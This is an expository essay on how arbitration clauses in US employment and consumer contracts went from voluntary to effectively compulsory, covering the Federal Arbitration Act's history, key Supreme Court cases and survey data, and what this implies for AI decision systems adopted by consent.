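# How Voluntary AI Decision Systems Can Become Compulsory: Lessons from Consumer and Employment Arbitration

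## Arbitration, consent and the degrees of choice

Arbitration is a private way of deciding disputes. The parties agree that a neutral person, the arbitrator, will hear both sides and make a ruling, which the courts enforce. Traders have long used it to settle disputes over late deliveries and spoiled goods. In the United States, clauses in ordinary contracts now commit tens of millions of people to arbitration, and many of them do not understand what they give up, as the law professor Imre Szalai argues in *Exploring the Federal Arbitration Act Through the Lens of History* (2016).

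Employers and companies made those people arbitrate by contract, without any legislature voting to require it. They relied on a 1925 statute whose promoters had told Congress that it concerned voluntary bargains between merchants. This history bears on the software that employers, courts and dispute services have begun to use to decide job applications, claims and lawsuits. They often introduce it as something people may refuse.

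### Awards and judgments

Suppose a phone company bills a customer, Ruth, $240 for roaming on a trip she never took. If they go to court, the judge issues a judgment, a public order that the winner can use to collect from the loser's bank account. The loser can ordinarily appeal on the ground that the judge got the law wrong. If they go to arbitration, the arbitrator issues an award, which is a private document. Arbitration is often confidential, and awards frequently come without reasons, as Horton (2024) points out in *Forced Robot Arbitration*. If the loser does not pay, the winner must ask a court to confirm the award, which gives it the force of a judgment.

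The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 (FAA) governs both the agreement to arbitrate and the arbitrator's award. Under section 2, a written arbitration clause in a contract involving commerce is "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud. In *Prima Paint v. Flood & Conklin*, a 1967 case between two businesses, the U.S. Supreme Court majority said the aim was to make arbitration agreements "as enforceable as other contracts, but not more so". Yet under the same ruling, if Ruth claims the company lied about its prices to get her signature, the arbitrator hears that claim. A court will hear a fraud claim only if the alleged lie concerned the arbitration clause itself.

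Once an arbitrator has ruled, a court "must" confirm the award unless one of a few exceptions applies, according to the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (FindLaw). The main exceptions are the four grounds in section 10 (*Same; vacation; grounds; rehearing*, U.S. Code, 2024). A court may cancel the award against Ruth if the company won it by corruption or fraud, or if the arbitrator was evidently partial, perhaps because of a hidden shareholding in the company. It may also cancel the award if the arbitrator refused to look at pertinent evidence, such as records placing her phone at home all month, or was guilty of similar misconduct. The fourth ground is that the arbitrator exceeded the powers the agreement gave, for instance by ruling on a debt that neither side had raised. Section 11 also lets a court correct slips such as an obvious miscalculation.

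An arbitrator who misreads Ruth's contract has done none of these things, so her $240 is gone. She and the company could not have agreed in advance to a fuller review either. In *Hall Street* the Court held by six votes to three that the statutory grounds are exclusive, though it left open whether "manifest disregard of the law" might be a further one, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards* (2008). Two merchants who want a quick and final answer may be glad of such narrow review. For everyone else, it means the original agreement matters a great deal, because a court will do so little to correct the outcome.

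### The merchants' statute and Senator Walsh's worry

Before 1925, either side could usually back out of an agreement to arbitrate at any time before the award. Courts would not order the reluctant party to arbitrate, and damages for the breach were nearly impossible to prove (Moses, *Statutory Misconstruction*, 2006). Charles Bernheimer, a New York cotton-goods merchant, became interested in the problem after a quarrel with a Chicago merchant over a shipment. A German friend told him that German law already made such agreements binding (Williams and Szalai, *A Centennial Birthday Wish*). Bernheimer and Julius Henry Cohen, the lawyer for the New York Chamber of Commerce, won a state statute in 1920 and then took their case to Congress.

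Cohen told Congress that the bill addressed three evils: delay in the courts, the expense of litigation, and results that business people did not regard as just. Its promoters described disputes between traders, such as a Wyoming farmer who sells a carload of potatoes to a dealer in New Jersey. Bernheimer said that 73 commercial organisations had endorsed the bill. Cohen also presented it as a rule of procedure for the federal courts that would leave state law alone. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a 1984 dissent reproduced by the O'Connor Institute, thought the legislative history on that point was about as unambiguous as such histories get. Congress passed the bill without a negative vote. Judicature's *100 Years of the Federal Arbitration Act* (2025) describes years of lobbying by trade associations and their attorneys before the bill passed.

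At a hearing on 31 January 1923, Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana objected that many contracts containing arbitration clauses were "really not voluntary things at all" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Sales and Contracts To Sell in Interstate and Foreign Commerce*, 1923). He was referring to insurance, railroad and employment contracts, where one side sets the terms and the other can only accept or refuse them. He said that "there is nothing for the man to do except to sign it", and that the man then loses his right to a court and must argue his case before a tribunal in which he has no confidence.

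W. H. H. Piatt, who spoke for the American Bar Association, answered that he would not favour any law that allowed a company to force such a contract on a man. "I think that ought to be protested against", he said, explaining that the bill concerned merchants trading goods with one another.

When the question came up again in 1924, Cohen was franker. He said courts had originally refused to enforce arbitration agreements because they feared that stronger parties would use them to strip weaker ones of their legal protection, and he conceded that this was "still true to some extent". But he thought other laws now addressed the problem. A federal statute protected shippers, and insurance companies needed the insurance department's approval before putting a term into a policy.

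Neither answer made it into the statute. Seamen and railroad workers had objected too, and the drafters excluded them in section 1, but the man with the insurance policy got only an assurance at a hearing. Section 2 contains no exception for take-it-or-leave-it contracts, only the general defences that apply to every contract, and Cohen's regulators could protect people only as long as they kept the power to do so. Justice Hugo Black relied on Walsh's exchange in his *Prima Paint* dissent.

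Scholars disagree about how much the hearings prove about the Act's intended scope. Moses concludes that the Act was never focused on dealings between merchants and consumers. Williams and Szalai are less sure. Mail-order firms were already using arbitration for consumer complaints in the 1920s, the Act's language is broad, and Bernheimer had hoped it would cover employment disputes. But Walsh objected to contracts that nobody could refuse, not to consumers freely choosing arbitration, and the promoters agreed with him about such contracts. The Supreme Court has since applied the Act to consumers and employees who signed contracts they could not refuse.

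### Five degrees of choice

Walsh and Piatt discussed only one way a person can end up in arbitration. There are at least five, and what happens to Ruth and her $240 depends greatly on which one applies.

The freest form of consent is a post-dispute agreement. Ruth complains about the charge, the company proposes arbitration, and she accepts or declines. By then she knows what the dispute is about and how much it is worth, and she can compare the arbitrator's fee and timetable with those of the small-claims court. If she declines, she keeps her right to sue and nothing else changes. The drawback is that both sides must agree after each has formed a view about which forum would favour it, so the side that expects to do better in court has good reason to decline.

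A separate agreement made before any dispute offers the next lower degree of choice. When Ruth opens her account, the company hands her a second document about arbitration, and the account opens whether or not she signs it. She can still refuse freely, but she is deciding about a dispute that does not exist and that she probably does not expect. A term like this, which covers future disputes, is called a pre-dispute clause, as are terms that arise by opt-out or as a condition of the contract.

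With an opt-out, the company puts the clause in its general terms and gives Ruth, say, thirty days to reject it by letter. She first reads the terms when the roaming charge appears in her seventh month, half a year after the deadline. Formally, she had the same choice as a customer who got the separate document, but the company has made silence count as consent, and most people do nothing about general terms.

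Where consent is a condition of the contract, Ruth cannot opt out by letter. Her only way to refuse the clause is to refuse the phone service. This is Walsh's case. How much freedom it leaves Ruth depends on what other phone companies offer, which she cannot learn from her own contract. If they all use the same clause, she can still legally refuse it, but only by going without a phone. That is de facto compulsion, meaning that refusal is legal but so burdensome, or leaves people with so little, that few can manage it.

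A statute can require arbitration without the parties' consent. If a legislature sends every phone bill dispute under $500 to an arbitration board, neither Ruth nor the company can refuse. She may still be better off than under a clause the company wrote, because elected legislators made the rules in public, voters can remove those legislators, and a court can decide whether the statute violates the constitution, including any right to a jury. The five degrees measure how much choice a person has, and a procedure can offer little choice and still be fair.

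### Three tests of consent

Ruth's signature shows that she agreed in law. Whether she consented in any fuller sense depends on whether she knew what she was agreeing to, had a comparable alternative, and could refuse without penalty.

Szalai cites a 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, which found that consumers generally do not know whether their credit card contracts contain arbitration clauses. Most of those whose contracts do contain one either do not know whether they can sue or wrongly believe that they can. American courts seldom release people from a clause because they did not know about it. Moses describes two decisions from 2004, one in which an appeals court held illiterate borrowers to a clause they did not know about, and another that did the same to a blind customer.

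The courts have a serious argument that no written contract would be worth much if people could escape any term they had not read. Nobody thinks Ruth should be excused from her monthly fee because she skipped the page it was on. But customers compare monthly fees, so a company that charges too much loses business. Very few customers compare arbitration clauses, so competition does little to keep the clauses fair, and Ruth learns what hers means only when she has a dispute.

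Whether a person has a comparable alternative depends on the market as well as the contract. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that wants Congress to end mandatory arbitration, argues that refusing to sign is rarely realistic because other sellers and employers impose similar terms. Anyone can check this claim by counting the contracts in a given trade that include such terms. The alternative also has to be usable. A right to have a court decide Ruth's complaint is not worth much if the hearing is two years away and the filing fee is more than $240.

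It can be hard to tell whether a company is penalizing people for refusing arbitration. Losing a job for refusing is plainly a penalty, and so is a slower queue or a mark on a file. But suppose a company takes five dollars a month off the bill of every customer who accepts arbitration. Customers who refuse then pay five dollars a month more to keep the right to sue. If arbitration saves the company that much per customer, the difference is arguably a price rather than a penalty. If it saves only fifty cents, most of the difference is there to discourage refusal. An outsider cannot tell which without seeing the company's costs.

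| How Ruth comes to arbitration | Did she know? | Had she a comparable alternative? | What did refusing cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-dispute agreement | Yes, including what the dispute is | Yes, if a court is within reach | Nothing |
| Separate agreement before a dispute | Probably of the clause, not of the dispute | Yes, the same account without it | Nothing, if the company treats refusers alike |
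| Opt-out | Usually not until too late | Yes, for thirty days | A letter, sent in time |
| Condition of the contract | Often not | Only if a rival offers service without the clause | The account |
| Compulsion by statute | Makes no difference | No | She cannot refuse |

### Why AI decision systems arrive by consent

An AI decision system is software that makes, drafts or largely determines a decision about a person or a dispute. Examples include a program that rejects the lowest-ranked half of job applications and an AI arbitrator that drafts or issues an award. Horton uses a narrower definition, a computerised process with no exercise of human discretion. The wider definition matters because a person who only glances at the software's draft before signing it adds little discretion.

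AI decision systems usually begin with consent, partly because an arbitrator, unlike a judge, gets power only from the parties. A company that wants software to settle its disputes privately therefore needs the other side's agreement. David Evans, writing in Full Court Press' *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law* (2026), opposes court enforcement of machine-made awards, yet he calls party autonomy, the freedom of parties to settle disputes as they choose, the strongest argument for it. He accepts that people can validly agree to let software decide, but whether the FAA would then require a court to enforce the result is disputed. As Evans notes, people can also bind themselves to a coin toss, which suggests that consent guarantees little about the quality of a decision.

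The other reason is that consent gives operators an answer to objections. If a system makes mistakes or cannot explain its rulings, its operator can reply that anyone who minds may ask for a human. In 2019 an AI system called Xiaozhi questioned the parties to a lending dispute in Hangzhou, China, analysed their evidence and issued a ruling, all in thirty minutes. According to Horton, it handles debt cases with the parties' consent and under human oversight.

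He expects forced arbitration in the United States to develop differently. An arbitration provider such as the American Arbitration Association, which supplies arbitrators and rules, would license a decision-making program and write rules for automated cases. Businesses would then require the procedure in their contracts, or adopt the provider's rules by reference. The parties would submit written arguments, and the program would produce the award.

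Lawyers would call that consent too, though by the degrees above it is a condition of the contract. It also makes the test of knowledge harder to pass, because Ruth would have to know both that her contract sends disputes to arbitration and that the arbitrator may be a program. If her clause adopts whatever rules the provider has in force when she files her complaint, the provider could replace the arbitrator with software by changing those rules, without her signing anything new.

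## Employment arbitration in the United States

More than half of large American employers now make arbitration a condition of the job for at least some staff, an arrangement Senator Walsh objected to in 1923. The Supreme Court upheld such clauses in three decisions between 1991 and 2018, and the worker in each case had agreed to arbitration in a different way.

### A registration form, a job application and an email

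Robert Gilmer joined the brokerage Interstate/Johnson Lane in May 1981 as a manager of financial services, a job that required him to register with several stock exchanges. On the industry's standard registration form, he agreed to arbitrate any dispute with his firm if the exchanges' rules required it. Rule 347 of the New York Stock Exchange required arbitration of every dispute about a broker's employment or dismissal. In 1987 the firm dismissed him at 62 and, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), replaced him with a 28-year-old he had trained. He sued for age discrimination, and the firm asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration.

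The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the firm by seven votes to two in *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991). Justice Byron White reasoned that a worker who agrees to arbitrate keeps every right under the discrimination statute and changes only the forum that rules on them. Gilmer had to show that Congress wanted age claims to stay in court, and he could not. His lawyer objected that he had not agreed freely, since every employee had to sign. White answered that unequal bargaining power did not justify a blanket refusal to enforce arbitration agreements in employment. Courts could look for coercion or fraud case by case, and he saw no sign that either had affected Gilmer, an experienced businessman.

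Gilmer could legally have refused to sign, but the exchanges required the form, so he would have had to sign it at another member firm too. Refusing would have kept him out of his trade as well as the job.

White also addressed the concern that if arbitrators took over discrimination cases, courts would have fewer chances to interpret the statute. He thought this unlikely to matter because he doubted that "all, or even most" people with age discrimination claims would have signed arbitration agreements.

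Gilmer had made his promise to the exchanges, outside any employment contract, so the Court left open whether the FAA covered employment contracts. Section 1 excludes the contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". Horton (2025), in *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500*, points out that W. H. H. Piatt, who had assured Walsh that the bill was about merchants, explained at the 1923 hearing that these words excluded every employee Congress then had the power to regulate. On that reading, the Act could not take away an ordinary shop worker's right to sue.

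Saint Clair Adams applied in 1995 for a sales job at a California branch of Circuit City, an electronics chain. To be hired, he had to sign an application form that committed him to arbitrate any claim arising from the job. Two years later he sued the company for discrimination in state court. In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that section 1 of the Federal Arbitration Act excludes only transport workers. It read the section's phrase "any other class of workers" in light of the two trades named just before it, seamen and railroad employees. *When Is Cost an Unlawful Barrier to Alternative Dispute Resolution?* (LeRoy and Feuille, 2002) took the close vote as a sign that the policy remained controversial. After the ruling, almost any private employer could put an arbitration clause in its application form and expect a court to enforce it.

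Adams had more choice than Gilmer, at least in theory, because most stores in 1995 would not have asked him to sign an arbitration agreement. But people in his position may not have known there was anything to avoid. When the researcher Zev Eigen interviewed Circuit City employees some years later, most did not know they had signed an arbitration agreement or did not understand what it meant, even though the Supreme Court had by then decided a case about their employer's clause.

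The third employer, Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that makes medical records software, emailed an arbitration agreement to its existing employees in April 2014. The agreement covered wage claims and included a class waiver, a term that bars people from bringing their claims together. Employees accepted it by continuing to work at Epic. Jacob Lewis, a technical writer, later sued for unpaid overtime on behalf of himself and his colleagues. He argued that the waiver violated the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 statute that protects workers who act together.

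The Court rejected the argument in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), again by five votes to four. It held that the labour statute does not displace the FAA, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements "according to their terms" (quoted in Horton, *Forced Robot Arbitration*). Lewis could have refused the term only by resigning, whereas Gilmer and Adams had at least been given it before they started work, when they could refuse it by not taking the job. The waiver also made arbitration less useful to Lewis, because few people will pursue a few hundred dollars of overtime alone against an employer that can spend far more on defending the claim.

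### From 2 per cent of companies to 60 million workers

White's prediction that most claimants would remain free to sue held for about a decade. The best-known evidence of what happened next is in *The growing use of mandatory arbitration* (2018) by Alexander Colvin, a professor of conflict resolution at Cornell University, which gathers the earlier surveys and adds one of his own. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, paid for and published Colvin's survey. Horton has since counted arbitration clauses among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

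| Year of the data | Who was counted | Share using arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Corporations with non-union workplaces | 2.1% of companies |
| 1995 | Private workplaces, in a federal survey | 7.6% |
| 2003 | Telecommunications workplaces only | 14.1%, with 22.7% of non-union staff |
| 2017 | Private workplaces with 50 or more staff | 53.9%, with 56.2% of non-union staff |
| 2022 list | Fortune 500 companies | 53%, for at least some non-union workers |

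These figures can't be joined into a single trend line because the researchers asked different questions of different employers. The common claim that a quarter of the workforce was covered by the early 2000s is based on one industry. Still, differences in method can't fully account for a rise from a few per cent to more than half.

For the 2017 figure, Colvin's team at Cornell drew a sample of workplaces from a commercial database of businesses, balanced by state population. They telephoned the person in charge of hiring at each one, reasoning that managers know what is in the paperwork and that employees often do not remember signing it. Of the 1,530 workplaces approached, 728 responded and 627 answered the key questions, giving a margin of error of about four percentage points. Half of the managers (50.4 per cent) said that staff had to sign an arbitration agreement. Another 3.5 per cent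 had, like Epic, announced arbitration as company policy without requiring a signature. Larger workplaces used arbitration clauses more often, so the share of workers covered was slightly higher than the share of workplaces. Colvin multiplied the share of workers by the 107 million non-union workers in the private sector to estimate that 60.1 million were covered.

That last step is the weakest, because he surveyed no workplace with fewer than 50 staff but applied the same rate to the tens of millions of Americans who work in such places. In his own data, clauses were less common at employers with under 100 workers (49.8 per cent) than at those with 5,000 or more (67.7 per cent). If small businesses without a lawyer rarely use these clauses, the true total is lower, perhaps by many millions. Managers can also easily misreport their policies. In the 1995 survey, 9.9 per cent of workplaces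 initially reported that they required arbitration, but federal auditors found that nearly a quarter of those were wrong, some because they had confused it with the arbitration that unions negotiate.

Horton searched court filings and websites for clauses instead of conducting interviews, and found that 265 of the 500 companies (53 per cent) had used one on some non-union workers. His method misses any employer whose clause did not appear in those sources. It also counts a company in full when the clause covers only part of its staff. Walmart's clause in his sample, for example, binds delivery drivers and not its 1.6 million employees. The first error understates the use of clauses and the second overstates it, so his figure is close to Colvin's 54 per cent partly by luck. But the two methods have little in common, and both gave a figure of about half.

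The use of arbitration clauses varies by pay and industry. Colvin found them at 64.5 per cent of workplaces where average pay was below $13 an hour, and at 47.7 per cent of those paying between $17 and $22.49. In Horton's sample, 89 per cent of hotel, restaurant and leisure companies used them for workers, against 14 per cent of makers of industrial goods and materials. The California Supreme Court wrote in 2000 that such an agreement "stands between the employee and necessary employment", and that few jobseekers can turn down a job because of it. The law professor Stephen Ware had argued in 1996 that employment arbitration is generally consensual in the contract-law sense. Horton, a critic of these clauses, concedes that his numbers do not prove that workers lack alternatives. In most industries he found no clause at about four in ten large companies, though people looking for hotel work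 have much less choice.

Class waivers spread later. In 2017, with the *Epic* ruling pending, Colvin found that 30.1 per cent of employers that required arbitration had an explicit waiver, covering 24.7 million workers. Horton found one in 87 per cent of the clauses he collected that dated from 2020 or later. His figure includes both consumer and employment contracts and covers only giant companies, so the two are not strictly comparable, but Colvin had predicted an increase if the employers won.

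### Who wins

Workers win about 21 per cent of the employment cases that arbitrators decide, according to an Economic Policy Institute figure cited by the Center for Popular Democracy (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against forced arbitration. The Center adds that workers win 59 per cent as often in arbitration as in federal court and 38 per cent as often as in state court, which implies win rates of about 36 per cent in federal trials and 55 per cent in state trials. Workers who win in arbitration also receive less. In Colvin's 2011 study of cases at the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest provider, the median award to a successful employee was $36,500, compared with about $176,000 in federal discrimination trials.

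The court and arbitration cases in these comparisons are not alike. The court figures cover only trials, and most lawsuits end before trial. A federal judge can dismiss a weak claim based on written filings, and arbitrators do this less often. Suppose 100 workers take the same mix of claims to each forum, and 21 of the claims are good. The arbitrator hears all 100 claims, and 21 workers win. The judge dismisses the 42 weakest claims, and 21 of the remaining 58 workers win at trial, which is 36 per cent. The win rates differ by as much as in the real figures, even though every worker gets the same result in both forums.

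Differences in dismissal could account for the whole federal gap, though the win rates don't establish that they do. The gap with state courts is harder to explain this way, because state judges would have to dismiss 62 of every 100 claims, and they generally dismiss fewer employment cases before trial than federal judges do. State trials also include more contract disputes, which may be easier to win than discrimination claims. Differences in pay explain at least part of the difference in awards, since arbitration clauses are most common where pay is lowest, and low-paid workers lose less money than managers when they lose the same number of months' wages.

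Selection can also hide a disadvantage to employees in arbitration. Colvin reports that lawyers are less willing to take clients who have signed arbitration agreements, because they expect to win less often and for smaller sums. If lawyers turn away all but the best of these claims, the ones that reach an arbitrator should be stronger than average, and a 21 per cent win rate then looks worse. Nobody has sent the same claims to both arbitration and court, so the size of any real disadvantage is unknown.

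The evidence on repeat players avoids some of this problem because it compares arbitrations with one another. A repeat player is a party that often returns to the same forum, and in employment this is nearly always the employer. In the 2011 study, employees won less often, and won less money, against employers that appeared in several cases. This may be because big companies have better lawyers and settle their weak cases early. Colvin also found that employees did worse when the arbitrator had already handled a case involving the same employer, which fits the suspicion that arbitrators favour whoever is likely to hire them again. But an employer with hundreds of cases will inevitably meet some arbitrators more than once, so this second pattern may partly reflect the first. In *Gilmer*, White declined to presume that arbitrators would be biased, and pointed out that the exchange's rules let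 each side challenge them. Workers can make little use of this right without knowing how the arbitrator has ruled before, and 32 per cent of the employment clauses in Horton's sample require confidentiality.

### The claims nobody files

Win rates cover only workers who file claims, and few workers do. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) received 2,879 employment cases in 2016. It handles about half of all mandatory employment arbitrations, so the national total was around 5,758, or one for every 10,400 workers covered by mandatory arbitration.

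Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, compared this with the rate at which workers file employment lawsuits in federal and state courts. She estimated that if covered workers filed arbitration claims at the same rate, there would be between 206,000 and 468,000 arbitrations a year, 35 to 80 times the actual number.

Her estimate assumes that covered workers would otherwise sue as often as everyone else. They might sue less, because many are low-paid, and low-paid workers have trouble finding lawyers whether or not they have signed an arbitration agreement. Employers with arbitration clauses may also have internal complaint procedures that settle some disputes before anyone files. Her count of arbitrations is rough too. It doubles one provider's figure and predates the campaigns in which lawyers for gig workers filed thousands of claims at once. Even if half the expected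 claims would never have been filed and the true number of arbitrations were twice as high, covered workers would still be filing at a small fraction of the ordinary rate.

If Estlund's figures are even roughly right, most claims by covered workers reach neither a judge nor an arbitrator. That would weaken White's reassurance that courts would keep interpreting the law because most claims would still reach them.

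### Estreicher's defence

The best-known argument for these clauses starts with the claim that courts already fail ordinary workers. In *Saturns for Rickshaws*, Estreicher (2001) compared the routes to justice to vehicles. Well-paid employees get a "cadillac", a lawsuit with a lawyer and a jury, while everyone else gets a "rickshaw", which in practice means a complaint to an overloaded government agency. Arbitration would be a Saturn, a mid-priced American car of the 1990s, because it would be cheaper and faster than litigation and open to most people. Estreicher, a law professor at New York University, was also co-counsel for Circuit City in the *Adams* case. He has kept to the argument, and Estreicher (2025) appears in a collection of influential writings on dispute resolution.

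Estreicher argues that employers and workers would seldom agree to arbitrate after a dispute arises, even though the worker would then know what is at stake. A hypothetical worker, Denise, packs boxes full time for $13 an hour. Her employer fires her illegally, and she loses $6,760 in wages over thirteen weeks out of work. A lawyer paid a third of her winnings would earn about $2,250, which would cover only a few days' work, so no lawyer takes the case. Denise proposes arbitration. Her employer declines because it knows that she cannot realistically sue, and because the main arbitration providers would ask it for a deposit of more than $1,000 to hear her case.

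An executive at the same company who earned $180,000 and spent two years out of work would have lawyers competing for her case. The company would gladly arbitrate, but she would refuse because she wants a jury. In both disputes, one side does better by refusing to arbitrate. Before a dispute arises, neither side knows which kind it will have, so a clause signed on the first day of work can commit the company to arbitrate claims like Denise's in return for keeping claims like the executive's away from a jury.

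This is a serious argument, and it explains why post-dispute agreements, the freest of the five degrees of choice, may also be the rarest. It also shows that Denise gets her forum because the executive and any low-paid worker with an unusually strong claim lose their juries. A rule that bound only the employer, and let workers choose once they had a dispute, would give Denise her hearing without taking juries away from other workers. The 2022 statute on sexual harassment similarly leaves the choice to the person bringing the claim, though it does not oblige the employer to arbitrate if asked. By Estreicher's reasoning, employers would stop offering arbitration on such terms, because they would be paying for small claims and still facing juries in the large ones.

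Bodie (2004), in *Questions About the Efficiency of Employment Arbitration Agreements*, weighed the costs and benefits of agreeing to arbitrate before and after a dispute, and doubted that agreeing beforehand is as efficient as it looks. One reason for doubt is that a new employee has no idea what a future claim will be worth, while an employer with thousands of staff can estimate fairly well what its disputes will cost over a year. Bingham and Good, in *A Better Solution to Moral Hazard in Employment Arbitration*, go further and call for a ban on pre-dispute clauses. They describe mandatory arbitration as imposed by a stronger party that arbitrates repeatedly on a party that usually does so only once.

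Estlund's figures are the strongest evidence against the claim that arbitration gives a hearing to people the courts shut out. Workers covered by arbitration agreements file far fewer claims than other workers. If the claim were true, they should file more, including a great many small ones. The prospect of a cheap hearing surely leads some employers to settle early, but nobody has counted enough of these settlements to explain a gap of hundreds of thousands of claims a year. It seems more likely that covered workers do not know they can file, or do not think it worth doing without a lawyer.

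Estreicher insists that the arbitration be properly designed, but many clauses fall short of that. LeRoy and Feuille described agreements that made workers pay large sums for the arbitrator, which could leave them with no forum they could afford. In Horton's more recent sample, 16 per cent of the employment clauses still required the worker to pay part of the arbitrator's fee, and 7 per cent shortened the time allowed for filing a claim. About a fifth made arbitration compulsory for the worker while letting the employer go to court over the claims it was most likely to bring, such as trade secret claims. But 42 per cent contained none of the troubling terms he looked for.

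### Thirty days to refuse

Business groups also answer the charge of compulsion by arguing that workers can often opt out, and lobbyists have told regulators that most clauses allow it. Horton found an opt-out in only 20 per cent of the clauses he studied, which came from both employment and consumer contracts.

Where opt-outs exist, very few people seem to use them. In a lawsuit over its clause, Uber estimated that up to 4,828 of its California drivers, or 2 per cent, may have opted out between February 2019 and August 2020, and the true figure is probably lower because some attempts failed. Facebook told a court that it had hired at least 252 employees of a certain rank between 2014 and 2018, and that none had used their right to reject its class waiver. Horton read hundreds of motions to force people into arbitration and found no plaintiff who claimed to have opted out. He admits that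 this proves little, since a company has no reason to file such a motion against someone who has opted out.

Paperwork is not the main obstacle to opting out of arbitration. Most companies accept an email with a name, an address and a signature, and the caterer Compass refunds the postage. A few companies make opting out harder. Salesforce counts an opt-out only after acknowledging it, and Kohl's requires a worker who says she opted out to prove it. More often, companies argue for arbitration next to the opt-out form. Penske Automotive tells new staff at some length that courts are backlogged, that legal fees often exceed what a worker collects, and that arbitration is in everyone's interest.

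Low use of opt-outs could mean that people are content with arbitration, that they never read the clause, or that they don't want to start a new job by refusing something. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Eigen's interviews at Circuit City suggest that lack of awareness is a large part of the reason. New employees may also be reluctant to refuse because the employer learns the name of everyone who opts out.

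An opt-out can make an arbitration clause harder for a worker to challenge, even if she never notices the opt-out. Courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable clause, which generally means one that is unfair both in how the employer obtained the agreement and in its terms. Employers argue that a worker who had thirty days to opt out cannot complain about how she came to agree, and many judges accept this without examining the terms.

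The right to opt out can determine whether a court enforces an employer's arbitration clause. After the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Arbitration Act covered Adams, a Circuit City employee, the federal appeals court in California found the company's clause full of unfair terms and refused to enforce it in 2002. That same year, the court enforced the same clause against another employee, Ahmed, because he had been given thirty days to reject it. In 2023, a federal judge in California likewise sent Sheri Shelton, a Walmart delivery driver, to arbitration. She had sued on behalf of more than 14,000 drivers for about $17.8 million in unpaid wages and other sums. The judge held that the opt-out made the agreement procedurally sound and declined to consider whether its terms were fair.

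The California Supreme Court had taken another view in 2007, in *Gentry v. Superior Court*. It looked at how the employer had presented the choice and found several signs that the worker's failure to opt out was not an informed decision.

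## Consumer arbitration in the United States

An employer can present an arbitration agreement to each new recruit, but banks that wanted arbitration in the 1990s already had millions of customers whose contracts left them free to sue. The banks needed a way to change those contracts without asking every customer to sign again.

### A notice with the monthly bill

In 1992 Bank of America notified its credit card and deposit customers in California, in a notice sent with their statements, that either side could now move a dispute from court to arbitration. The bank treated customers as having accepted unless they closed their accounts, which gave them even less choice than an opt-out would have.

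Bank of America added an arbitration requirement to its customer contracts by relying on a clause that let it change the terms by giving notice. Customers and consumer groups sued. A trial judge sided with the bank, but a California appeals court reversed that decision in *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998). The court reasoned that customers who agreed to let the bank change the terms would have expected changes to matters the contract already covered, such as interest rates and fees. Because the original contract had never mentioned how disputes would be settled, the bank could not use this power to add a new kind of term, especially one that took away customers' right to a jury.

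*Badie* slowed the banks only briefly. They could still put the clause in new customers' contracts, and courts in several other states accepted notices like Bank of America's. Delaware, the legal home of many card issuers, changed its banking law so that lenders could add arbitration by notice. By the end of 2009, issuers with arbitration clauses held 95.1 per cent of American credit card balances, according to a count by the law professors Peter Rutledge and Christopher Drahozal cited in the CFPB's *Arbitration Study* (2015).

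### What happens to a $30 claim

Vincent and Liza Concepcion bought a phone plan advertised as including free phones, but were charged $30.22 in sales tax on the phones' retail value. They sued in 2006, and their case became a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Their contract contained an arbitration clause with a class waiver. The phone company, by then AT&T Mobility, asked the court to make them arbitrate individually.

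Since 2005, California's highest court had refused to enforce class-action waivers in standard contracts when customers accused a company of cheating large numbers of people out of small sums. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that rule by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that class proceedings would make arbitration slower, costlier and more formal, and would expose companies to huge losses with almost no right of appeal. The Court held that California's rule obstructed the Federal Arbitration Act, which therefore pre-empted it, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

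Suppose a company wrongly charges a million customers $30.22 each and collects $30.2 million. A lawyer paid a third of the winnings would earn about $10 for representing one customer and about $10 million for representing all of them. A class waiver leaves only the $10 fee, so no lawyer takes the work, and few customers will spend an evening filling in forms to get $30 back. A federal appeals court observed in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". If 200 customers file anyway and all get refunds, the company pays out about $6,000 and keeps the rest.

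AT&T had written its clause with this objection in mind. It paid the costs of arbitration and promised any customer who won more than its last settlement offer at least $7,500, later $10,000, plus double legal fees. The trial judge thought the Concepcions would do better on these terms than in a class action, which might have paid them a few dollars after several years, and was probably right about them. But the company can avoid the bonus by offering to refund the $30.22 as soon as a customer complains. In practice the clause gives a refund to people who notice the charge, know they can arbitrate and take the trouble to do so.

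Lower courts had doubted that many customers would file for arbitration. Horton cites a later count that supports their doubt. Between 2017 and 2019, an average of 172 of AT&T's roughly 150 million wireless customers filed each year. He also points out that the Supreme Court could have limited its ruling to clauses as generous as AT&T's. It did not, so companies can use a class waiver without promising customers a bonus.

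*American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013) raised the same problem as *Concepcion*, but under a federal statute instead of state law. A restaurant in Oakland, California, accused American Express of breaching antitrust law by using its market power to make merchants accept its credit cards at inflated fees. Proving this would take an economist's report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, and the most the restaurant could win was $38,549. Earlier cases had suggested that courts might refuse to enforce an arbitration clause that left people with no effective way to use a federal right. Scalia, writing for a majority of five to three, held that the restaurant still had its right, even if exercising it was not worth the expense. Justice Elena Kagan summarised this as "Too darn bad" in her dissent.

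In 2019 the Court went further in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* and held that judges may not infer permission for class arbitration from an ambiguous contract. Horton observes that a company can now rule out class actions just by not mentioning them.

### Who was covered, and who knew it

After the financial crisis, Congress ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to study arbitration in consumer finance and allowed it to restrict the practice if the findings supported doing so. The Bureau's staff collected about 850 contracts and published their results in March 2015. The Bureau issued a rule restricting arbitration in 2017, but Congress soon cancelled it.

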